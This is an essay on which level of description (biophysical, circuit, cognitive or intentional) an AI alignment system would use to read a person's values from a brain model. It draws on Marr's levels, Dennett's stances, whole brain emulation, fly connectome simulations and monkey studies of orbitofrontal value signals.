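# At Which Level of Description Should Values Be Read from a Brain?

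## What a level of description is, and why it matters for reading values from a brain

A level of description is a choice of which states and variables to use in describing a system, leaving out finer detail. A physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by the position and speed of every molecule, or by its temperature, pressure and density, and both descriptions are true. A brain allows more choices. One can describe it as ions and membranes, as cells that form circuits, as processes that store and compare information, or in terms of what the person it belongs to wants and fears.

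People usually pick the level of description that suits the job, but the choice is harder in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, or in ways that are good for them. Some proposals in that field would have an AI learn what people value by examining their brains. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) assumes that such an AI has unlimited computing power and a causal model of the whole world, including every adult human brain in full low-level detail. A causal model lists variables and how each depends on the others, so the AI could work out what any of these brains would do in any situation. But if its designers told it to find out what one person values, it would still need to know which level of description of that person's brain to use.

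Even if a complete model of the brain contains the answer, somebody still has to say what to look for. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, imagined a scanner that records the state of every neuron at every moment. Love argued that scanning schoolchildren or people with depression would not tell anyone how to teach or treat them, and that the real work would start once the machine was running. Biologists have mapped the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that the map was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The comparison is limited, because a wiring map lacks the dynamics that the imagined AI would have. But no variable in a list of ion concentrations is labelled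 "value", so the AI has to group the variables and interpret the groups, and different ways of doing that may give different values, or none.

### Four terms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, Ana is a smoker who would rather quit than cut down, and would rather cut down than go on as before. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. But the two sets can imply different choices when there is risk. If Ana must choose between cutting down for certain and a coin flip between quitting and going on as before, she should be indifferent on the first set of numbers and take the coin flip on the second. So to guide choices under uncertainty, a utility function has to represent Ana's preferences among gambles as well as her ranking of outcomes.

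A decision algorithm is a formal model with beliefs, preferences and a rule for choosing. Often the beliefs are probabilities, the preferences are a utility function, and the rule is something like "take the action with the highest expected utility".

To claim that Ana's brain carries out such an algorithm, one needs an implementation map, which is a function that assigns a state of the decision algorithm to each brain state. The map must keep the brain and the algorithm in step. Let *b* be a brain state, *T* the brain's own change from one moment to the next, *D* one step of the algorithm, and *f* the map. The map must then satisfy *f(T(b)) = D(f(b))*. This means that letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for one step. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* includes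 a condition of this kind, along with further criteria for choosing among the algorithms that meet it.

Coarse-graining means grouping many fine states into one coarser state. A toy system might have four states, in which 1 and 3 always turn into each other, and so do 2 and 4. If we group 1 and 2 as A, and 3 and 4 as B, the coarse system alternates forever between A and B. If we instead group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, the coarse system never changes. Both groupings are faithful to the fine dynamics, because the current group determines the next one. Separating state 1 from the other three is not faithful, because the system sometimes moves from the larger group to 1 and sometimes stays. The fine dynamics therefore rule out some coarse-grainings but allow several others, which can look very different from each other. An implementation map that sends many brain states to one decision state is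 a coarse-graining that also labels the groups as beliefs and preferences.

### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels in the brain sciences comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who explained it in his book *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

Marr's computational level describes what the register computes and why. The register adds prices because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should come to the same amount as paying for them together, and buying an item and then returning it should leave a total of zero. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition, which is why the register should add prices and not, say, multiply them.

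We can also ask how the register adds. It needs a representation for the numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm that works on that representation, such as adding the digits from the right and carrying. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Finally, we can ask what physically carries out the algorithm. A child with a pencil and a register full of transistors may follow the same one. Marr also gave the example of a machine built from Tinkertoy, a wooden construction toy, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

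Marr thought these three questions (what is computed and why, by what algorithm, and in what physical form) were only loosely connected, and that some phenomena need an answer to just one or two of them. Afterimages have mainly to do with the physical mechanism of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that flips between two three-dimensional readings, and few people would accept an explanation of it that left out those readings, however much detail it included about neurons. Marr gave priority to the computational level. He thought that nobody could explain perception from neurons alone, just as nobody could work out how birds fly by looking only at their feathers.

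An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with mechanisms separate from hardware. Poggio has since recalled that the idea grew out of his work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, where the top level was the organism's behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. This change matters for reading values from a brain. Suppose a cash register drops a digit whenever the total passes a thousand. The dropped digit is part of its behaviour, but we can call it an error because the register's computation, in Marr's sense, is still addition. A method for finding out what people value needs some such distinction, because people do things that they themselves regard as mistakes.

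Researchers still disagree about how well the three levels separate in a living brain. Pillow (2024) argues that they do not separate cleanly, and that neuroscientists found grid cells and hippocampal replay by looking at the tissue, without a theory of the computation to guide them. Máté Lengyel argued the other side in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*.

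### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar-looking distinction a decade before *Vision*, for a different purpose. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player would predict the machine's move from its actual state and the laws of nature, tracing electrical energy from the keyboard to the printer. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be pointless labour in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program, assuming that every part works as designed, whether it is a strategy-generator, a multiplier or a single transistor. From the intentional stance, the player credits the machine with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information about the board, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it.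 By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for the first two methods, so the intentional stance was a human opponent's best hope of predicting their moves.

The design stance fails when a part breaks, which only the physical stance can foresee. The intentional stance fails whenever the design is less than optimal. It is also circular, as Dennett admitted, because we have to assume a person's beliefs to infer her desires from her actions, and assume her desires to infer her beliefs. When a prediction about her goes wrong, we first revise what we thought she knew or how much we thought she cared about something, and only later doubt that she is rational.

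In this paper, Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer allows us to predict its behavior, not that it really has them. His later argument that beliefs and desires are real patterns goes further. He wrote that the decision to adopt a stance is pragmatic. This suits a chess player, who wants to predict the computer's moves in order to win. The designers of a value-reading AI want something other than prediction, so it is less clear what "pragmatic" would mean for them.

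### Where the two schemes match

Marr's hardware level seems to pair naturally with Dennett's physical stance, his algorithmic level with the design stance, and his computational level with the intentional stance. The last pairing has some basis, because both include a standard that the real system may fail to meet. Marr's computational level includes an argument that the operation suits the task, and Dennett's intentional stance assumes that the system does what is best given its goals. Love observes that cognitive scientists now routinely take Marr's computational level to mean the optimal way of turning inputs into outputs.

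But the problems specified at the computational level need not involve beliefs and desires, as *Lecture 10*, Mallon's notes for students of cognitive science, points out. A cash register, for example, has a computational level, and we can see that it adds without crediting it with desires. An AI could therefore know what every part of Ana's brain computes, and why, and still have no statement of what Ana wants. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's version of the three levels is closer to Dennett on this point. *Leveling the Field*, by Kersten, West and Brook, describes Pylyshyn's top level as explaining behaviour by what the individual believes and desires.

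Dennett's stances and Marr's levels also match only loosely lower down. Dennett's design stance covers even transistors, which Marr would count as hardware. The physical stance differs from the design stance in making no reference to function. By that test, much of neuroscience belongs to the design stance, because calling something a reward circuit already says what it is for.

### Levels of size and levels of question

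Scientists also use the word "level" in at least two senses, and they confuse these senses in arguments about the brain.

One sense of "level" is size. Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988), in *Computational Neuroscience*, describe many levels of organisation in the nervous system between molecules and whole systems, including local circuits, columns, layers and maps. Going up a level means looking at something bigger that is made of the things below. New properties can appear at higher levels. For example, some neural circuits produce a rhythm that no single pacemaker cell generates.

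Theories at Marr's three levels, by contrast, describe the same system in different ways, as Carl Craver says in the *Size levels* section of his 2015 essay on levels. An algorithm is not bigger than the hardware that runs it, and it is not made of hardware in the way a circuit is made of cells. Craver infers that it is odd to say that an algorithm causes the computation it carries out, or that moving molecules cause the temperature of the soup, since the temperature consists in their average energy of motion. Things of different sizes, however, often act on each other, as when a five-millimetre louse attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale.

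Craver adds that context can change the computation while the algorithm stays the same. If the inputs are logarithms, a procedure for subtraction carries out division. Sejnowski and colleagues make a similar point with the slide rule, in which one piece of wood slides along another. It multiplies only because the marks on the wood stand for logarithms. If brains are like slide rules in this respect, an AI that examined the tissue but ignored what its states stand for would miss part of what the brain computes. This is partly why Ku's assumption that the AI has a model of the world as well as of the brain matters.

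In *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), the philosopher Ron McClamrock argued that Marr's scheme conflates the two senses of "level", because the step from computation to algorithm changes both the grain of the description and the kind of question being asked. He proposed separating the two, so that the number of levels of organisation in a brain is an empirical matter and one can ask Marr's three questions at each level. A post on a philosophy blog, *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, makes the same point using brain systems, areas, networks and neurons as the levels.

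With that in hand, one can sort the four levels at which people have proposed to look for values.

| Candidate level | What the description mentions | Sense of "level" | Nearest of Marr's questions | Nearest of Dennett's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biophysical | molecules, membranes, ion channels, synapses | size | in what physical form | physical |
| Circuit | activity and connections of neurons and brain regions | size | in what physical form | physical, or design once parts have functions |
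| Cognitive | representations and the steps that process them | question | by what algorithm | design |
| Intentional | a whole person's beliefs, desires and reasonable action | question | what and why, with beliefs and desires added | intentional |

The levels on this list are related in different ways. Moving from the biophysical to the circuit level is ordinary coarse-graining, from smaller things to larger ones. Moving from the circuit to the cognitive level requires a claim about what some activity represents, but it need not involve anything larger. The intentional level is defined by the assumption that a person acts reasonably, given what she believes and wants, rather than by size, even though a person is bigger than a brain region.

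### One cigarette, four descriptions

On Sunday Ana resolves to quit. On Wednesday evening a friend puts a packet on the table, and she reaches for it.

A biophysical description includes ions passing through channels in the membranes of her nerve cells, voltages crossing thresholds, transmitter molecules crossing synapses, and impulses reaching the muscles of her arm, but it has no variable for wanting.

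At the circuit level, seeing the packet activates pathways that years of smoking have strengthened, and this activity outweighs activity in the frontal regions that help her stick to a plan.

At the cognitive level, one process looks up how rewarding a cigarette has been in settings like this and gives reaching for it a high score. Another process works through the consequences and either gives reaching a low score or does not finish in time.

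At the intentional level, Ana wants a cigarette, wants to quit, and believes that one cigarette will not matter. Even at this level, the same arm movement fits two readings. Either she cares more about the cigarette, at least on Wednesday evening, or she cares more about quitting and has slipped.

### What the disagreement is about

Which level is best depends largely on three questions. One is whether the extracted values, meaning the preferences or utility function that a method reads from a brain or its behaviour, change with the level. If every workable level gave Ana the same ranking of smoking and quitting, the AI could use whichever level needed the least computation. The sketch above suggests that the rankings might differ, but it is weak evidence.

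People also disagree about whether higher-level descriptions capture causes that lower ones miss. If the ions include everything that moves Ana's arm, a higher-level description may be only a convenient summary. But if her resolution or her craving makes a difference that shows up only at the higher level, an AI that looked only at the ions would miss something real.

The remaining question is whether facts about the brain can settle the choice of level without a value judgement. Kersten and colleagues read Marr's levels as tools of inquiry and contrast them with those of the computer scientist Allen Newell, who held that levels are a property of nature. On Newell's view, an AI might discover the right level as it would any other fact about the brain. If levels are tools, the right one depends on its purpose. Here the purpose is to decide which of Ana's inclinations an AI should act on, and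 Ana may have her own views about that.

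## The case for the biophysical level

An AI with a complete biophysical description of Ana's brain can compute any coarser description from it, but it cannot recover the biophysical description from a coarser one. Suppose two states of her brain have the same neural firing and differ only in the proteins at her synapses, and she would refuse the cigarette in one state and take it in the other. An AI with a description of only the firing could not tell these states apart. The example is invented but plausible, since regular smoking changes the number of receptor proteins that bind nicotine.

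The best argument for the biophysical level is that any coarser description discards detail before anyone knows whether that detail matters to what the person values. Neuroscientists accept this loss because they have too little data and computing power, but the AI that Ku imagines has enough of both.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

The most developed form of this view is whole brain emulation, scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out what this would take. It followed a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists, brain-scanning experts and others.

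*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs for the same inputs. An emulation also has to go through the same internal steps, so that its states match the original's one to one at some chosen level of detail. (An implementation map does not have to be one to one.) The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. Presumably the same is true of preferences the writer never wrote down.

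Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that people can emulate a brain without understanding the whole of it, as long as they have a database of its low-level parts and know the local rules by which those parts change over time. If that is right, they could copy Ana's craving and her resolution, each at its proper strength, without a theory of what a craving is.

### How far down to copy

Even an emulation leaves something out, so its builders have to decide what to include. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of eleven levels of emulation from John Fiala, a workshop participant. From the third level on, each level adds detail to the one before.

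| Rung | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | information and how the brain processes it, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | brain regions as modules, and the connections between them |
| 3 | populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | the firing of neurons, and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
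| 7 | concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | how proteins fit together into complexes |
| 9 | where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | the positions of single molecules |
| 11 | quantum interactions |

The biophysical level starts roughly at rung 5. Further down, a model requires more computing power but less understanding, because scientists know the basic mechanics of molecules much better than they know what a brain region computes.

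The builders of an emulation can leave out the lowest levels of physical detail only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Two scales are separate when the larger or slower dynamics are not sensitive to the details of the smaller or faster ones. In a computer, for example, one can follow the logic without tracking the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so one cannot predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the brain might have a cut-off at the synapse, where a simple model of its effects on signals could replace the detailed chemistry. But they do not claim to know, and they say that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no cut-off.

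There is some reason to worry that small physical details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. They also point out that even three neurons can behave chaotically, in which case tiny differences grow until two copies diverge. They therefore count an emulation as successful if it behaves as the original might have behaved with different random noise. This standard seems reasonable for values too. If a few stray ions determine whether Ana reaches for the packet on Wednesday, that one reach is weak evidence of what she values, and it would be enough for the emulation to get the probability of her reaching right.

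In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that an emulation would need rungs 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought that it might need elements from rungs 8 or 9, at least at first. So even these enthusiasts were willing to leave out most of the molecular detail. That weakens the argument from caution, because whether a cut-off is safe depends on what one wants to preserve. A model could reproduce Ana's walk and vocabulary but get her temptations wrong.

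The poll is also weak evidence. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene complained that the workshop's white paper dealt almost entirely with scanning structure. It did not address how to identify what an unknown system does, which he considered fundamental to the question of how much detail an emulation needs. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central unresolved question, and they think only experiments can answer it.

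### What the fly experiments show

The best experiments so far use the fruit fly, because researchers have its connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) turned the map of an adult fly's brain into a network of 127,400 simulated neurons. Each neuron sums its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a constant, which was the only free parameter, and its sign is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The model belongs near rung 4 and omits almost everything below it.

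The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, the motor neuron fired in every run at a moderate level of stimulation. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 run out of 100. The team then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would move the proboscis if activated, and activated the same types with light in live flies. The proboscis moved for 10 of the 11 types predicted to move it, but for only 4 of the other 95.

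The model also predicted grooming well. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that can trigger grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only one group would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed it. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct. The figure falls to 84% without the screen of 106 cell types, where "no effect" was usually the right prediction.

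This is surprisingly good for such a crude model, and it supports a fairly high cut-off for simple reflexes. But the model's failures are more relevant to values. It did not predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. It also has no internal states such as hunger and thirst. These change how a real fly's taste neurons respond, so the fly's nearest equivalent of wanting something depends on them.

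Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended the approach with the nerve cord and a simulated body. They kept Shiu and colleagues' settings and trained nothing. Twenty simulated flies, with different inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources and reached 95% of them on average. The flies reached 18% when the team rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when the team replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off.

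Outside the body, the results were more mixed. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and only seven met all the criteria the team had written down in advance. Water alone did not activate the feeding neuron, though it would make a thirsty fly extend its proboscis. The escape pathway worked only after the team added an electrical synapse by hand. An odour activated 68% of the cells in one memory-related population, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, until the team cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength.

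Good behaviour can also come from the wrong mechanism. In Minnick and colleagues' model, stronger drive to the legs on one side turns the fly away from that side, while real flies turn towards it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, though its wiring came from an animal without legs. The same caution applies to the viral videos of 2026 in which fly brains seem to play computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demos whose code he could locate lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. A method that reads values from inside a brain model needs the model's internal workings to be right, and realistic behaviour is a poor test of whether they are.

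Theory helps explain why wiring only sometimes suffices. Two neurons that excite each other can behave differently even when their wiring is the same. If one incoming spike is enough to make either neuron fire, activity bounces back and forth forever. If each needs two spikes at once, activity dies out immediately.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. The other, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They adjusted the student to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Its predictions were well above chance even with only a few recorded neurons, whereas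 a student without the teacher's wiring failed to predict the unrecorded ones. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on the number of independent patterns of activity in the network, not on the number of neurons in it.

This suggests that wiring and a modest amount of recording can replace much of the biophysical detail for predicting neural activity. Extra realism still helps with new situations, though. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* that networks with biological constraints predicted the effects of unfamiliar interventions better than standard networks. This matters for an AI that reads values, because it has to work out what people would choose in circumstances they have never faced.

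None of these studies comes close to reading human values, and the data for a human version do not exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Ku's AI is assumed to have all the missing data.

### Is feeling physical?

A separate argument for the biophysical level concerns valence, or how good or bad an experience feels. *Principia Qualia* (Michael Edward Johnson, 2016) argues that valence is a physical property of a system and does not depend on which computation the system runs. It starts from integrated information theory, which holds that every conscious experience corresponds to a mathematical structure determined by the physical causes and effects within a system. Johnson conjectured that the more symmetrical this structure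 is, the more pleasant the experience.

If Johnson is right, an emulation of Ana on an ordinary computer might say and choose everything she would, yet feel nothing, or something quite different. An AI that described her only by her algorithm would miss how much her craving hurts. Johnson also objected that there is no fact about which computation a physical object performs, because the answer depends on how an observer groups and labels the object's states. How much something hurts does not seem to depend on an observer.

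Functionalists, who think that a mental state is defined by what it does, reply that pain is whatever state grabs attention, teaches avoidance and makes people complain. They also deny that a system performs a computation just because its states can be labelled that way, since the labels must also match what the system would do with other inputs. A thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers supports them. If someone replaced Ana's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way, she would go on saying, and apparently believing, that her craving is unpleasant. If feeling depended on the material, it would have to fade or change at some point without her noticing.

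That would be strange but not contradictory, and Johnson's supporters can accept it. Evidence is a harder problem for them, because to test whether symmetry goes with pleasure, researchers have to ask people how they feel or watch what they do, and both methods rely on the functional signs of feeling.

Even a perfect measure of valence would not measure what someone values. However pleasant Ana finds smoking, she may want to quit so that she lives to see her grandchildren grow up. An AI that treats her valence as her utility function makes the normative assumption that only feelings matter to her.

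### From a copy to a utility function

Suppose the emulation works. The AI's designers now have a second Ana, who is no clearer than the first about how much she wants to quit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions that some people hope emulations could provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but it does not examine this use. An emulation copies Ana without stating her utility function. To get one, somebody has to ask the copy questions, or watch it and interpret what it does. Either way, they treat some of its outputs as answers or choices, and "answer" and "choice" are not biophysical terms.

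Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in 2012, which he called a formalisation of indirect normativity. It defines the AI's goal as the result of a hypothetical deliberation. First, one uses detailed data about a particular person's brain to specify mathematically how that person would respond to any input. Then one imagines giving the person a safe environment, enormous amounts of time and computing power, and the chance to think, experiment and build tools. The AI should maximise whatever utility function the person eventually writes down. It can act on its best guess about that function without running the process.

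On this proposal, the simulated Ana states her own values, so nobody has to find them among her neurons. The designers have to interpret only her final output. This is the best reply for the biophysical level, because the low-level model can be as detailed as one likes and needs no labels for beliefs or desires.

Ku objects that simulating the whole person also simulates that person's biases. The simulated people might never get past their moral blind spots. The strangeness of their situation might drive them subtly insane, or they might gradually become different people whose values no longer match the originals'. Safeguards might help, but Ku sees them as ways to compensate for a bad input, and they could introduce distortions of their own. Ku would rather identify the process people use to reason about what they ought to do, and extrapolate from that alone.

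The objection is serious, because Ana, given a million years to think, could become very good at explaining why one cigarette will not matter. But people do sometimes notice their own biases, and more time and better tools should make that easier. Under Ku's alternative, an AI might mistake one of Ana's real concerns for a bias and leave it out, whereas the simulated Ana could at least speak up for it.

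Ku's remedy also requires a higher level of description. Ions behave the same way whether Ana is reasoning well or fooling herself, so an AI meant to keep the reasoning and drop the bias needs a description that distinguishes them. Christiano's proposal postpones that problem, but his designers still have to choose whether to simulate the Ana who made the resolution on Sunday or the Ana looking at the packet on Wednesday.

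## The case for the neural-circuit level

An AI working at the circuit level might not have to wait, as Christiano's designers do, for the simulated Ana to write down what she wants. If her brain computes a value for each option and picks the higher one, the AI could read those values from the neurons that compute them. On Wednesday evening it would see how much she wanted the cigarette and how much she wanted to leave it, in the same units, before she said or did anything. Neuroscientists have recorded what look like such signals in monkeys, and when they altered the signals, the monkeys' choices changed. Such a signal is therefore a much more concrete candidate for what someone values than anything in a list of ion concentrations.

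### Utility as a firing rate

Economists mostly treat utility as a useful fiction. Milton Friedman compared people making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he knew geometry. A utility function in this "as if" sense summarises choices without describing what happens in the head, so any numbers that predict the same choices are equally good.

The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher proposed a stronger view, which *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) calls "hard" utility. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, Glimcher defined subjective value as the mean firing rate of particular groups of neurons, in spikes per second. On this view, utility is a physical quantity, like blood pressure. A researcher with enough electrodes could measure whether the values behind Ana's ranking of quitting, cutting down and going on as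 before are 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1.

This works only if the neurons use one scale for everything she might choose. The common-currency hypothesis is that they do. It is attractive because a brain with a single scale can compare a cigarette with a walk, or money with food, by comparing two numbers. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, concluded that a few brain areas appear to encode values on a common scale, chiefly part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which doubts that people have a universal scale of value, summarises the human evidence. Activity in this area, in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex and in the striatum, deeper in the brain, follows the value people place on money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one experiment it followed the rate at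 which people would trade money for a look at an attractive face.

### Monkeys choosing juice

The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 study in which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from 931 individual neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys as they chose between juices in varying amounts. The researchers inferred the relative value of the juices from each monkey's choices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice equally often, then a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. The researchers could then check whether a neuron's firing followed value in those units or just the amount of liquid.

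Some neurons did follow value. As Petracca summarises the results, "offer value" neurons fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer. "Chosen value" neurons fired according to the value of whatever the monkey chose, so one of them would respond equally to a drop of grape and three drops of apple. "Chosen juice" neurons indicated only which juice the monkey had picked. The responses did not depend on where the juice appeared on the screen or which way the monkey had to move its eyes. These three signals are roughly the inputs and outputs one would expect of a circuit that compares values.

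A signal can accompany a choice without affecting it, though, so Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, passed electric current into the same region. In one experiment, two offers appeared on a screen one after the other. A strong current (at least 100 microamps) during the first offer shifted choices towards the second (29 sessions). The same current during the second offer shifted choices towards the first and made them more erratic (25 other sessions). The team interprets this to mean that the current disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen and, during the second offer, also the comparison between the two.

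Another experiment used a weaker current to raise values. This is difficult because the neurons for the two juices sit side by side, so the current reaches both groups. But these neurons adapt to the range of values they encounter, so the same current adds more value to the juice with the wider range. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate *r* rises in a straight line from zero to *r*max as the value *V* of a juice rises from zero to the top of its range, *R*. Then *r* = *r*max × *V*/*R*, and adding *d* spikes per second has the same effect as adding *d* × *R*/*r*max to the value. If one juice ranges over six units of value and the other over three, the current adds twice as much value to the first.

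Ballesta and colleagues therefore predicted that 50 microamps would push choices towards the juice with the wider range. In 97 sessions with two monkeys, it tended to do so, though the correlation between the size of the push and the difference in range was modest, at about 0.34 or slightly higher. The team also ran 33 pairs of sessions with the same juices and electrode, changing only the amounts on offer, and the bias usually moved in the predicted direction. Greater alertness caused by the current, or a favourite juice, would not easily explain that result.

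These results are far from enough to read Ana's values. Because of range adaptation, the same firing rate stands for different values on different days, so the AI would also need the range her neurons had adapted to. Padoa-Schioppa said in a WashU Medicine press release that the same circuit probably serves decisions about careers and marriage, but the evidence is about juice and cannot show that. Petracca points out that the value area in human imaging studies may not correspond to the one in monkeys, and that choices based on moral values do not seem to involve the orbitofrontal signal at all. If Ana wants to quit because she thinks she owes it to her family, the AI might be reading the wrong part of the brain.

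### Does the brain compute values at all?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not use a value signal by default. By "value" they mean a number that an option has independently of the other options, on a single scale for every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such a number when they need to, but doubt that people usually do.

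Hayden and Niv think much of the evidence for value signals is weak because it consists of neurons whose firing correlates with value. A better offer also attracts more attention and produces more vigorous movement, so neurons involved in either will correlate with value too. Worse, experimenters usually infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it. Hayden and Niv give the example of a bee swarm choosing a hive site. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to bees, but a scout typically checks three or four, and not very accurately, so its signal to the other bees correlates weakly with the site's quality. The swarm then decides mostly by a race in which sites with supporters attract more supporters, so it can choose well although no bee has computed any site's overall value.

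The neurons are also an inconsistent measure of value. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better options, some fire less, and most show no relationship with value. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. That looks more like a preference than a value, because the response already reflects a comparison. Tremblay and Schultz's result conflicts with a later finding by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad that some neurons' response to one juice did not depend on the other juice on offer.

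Hayden and Niv also point out that different ways of eliciting values give different answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but demanded a higher price to sell the second bet. If people were looking up a stored value, the two answers should agree. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked for them. If so, an AI that searched Ana's brain for the value of quitting before anyone had asked her about it might not find one.

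Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning based on reward, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. An actor-critic algorithm has two parts that together learn a policy. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, without rating individual actions. The actor holds a weight for each action, which goes up when the action turns out better than the critic's estimate and down when it turns out worse. Suppose that four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. With these weights it earns as much juice as possible, but anyone who read them as values would wrongly conclude that the fourth lever was worthless.

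People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. Someone comparing values would not do this, but someone who had learned "pick this one, avoid that one" might. A defender of value signals can reply that the brain stores values relative to their context, much as the monkeys' neurons adapt to a range. But then values from different contexts would no longer be comparable, which gives up much of the idea of a common currency.

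If Hayden and Niv are right, the AI could mistake Ana's habits for her values. Years of smoking would have raised the weight on reaching for a cigarette, regardless of how much she now values smoking.

They also propose a test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, then a new combination of two symbols that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should produce the same response as a single symbol that promises 0.2 ml. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had run this test.

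### The defenders' replies

The stimulation experiments are a partial answer, because they go beyond correlation. But experiments that switch the region off have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that silencing the middle part of the rat orbitofrontal cortex did not change how rats chose between foods. They had found the same for the outer part in an earlier study. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the outer part made mice choose erratically between juices. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum for a similar task.

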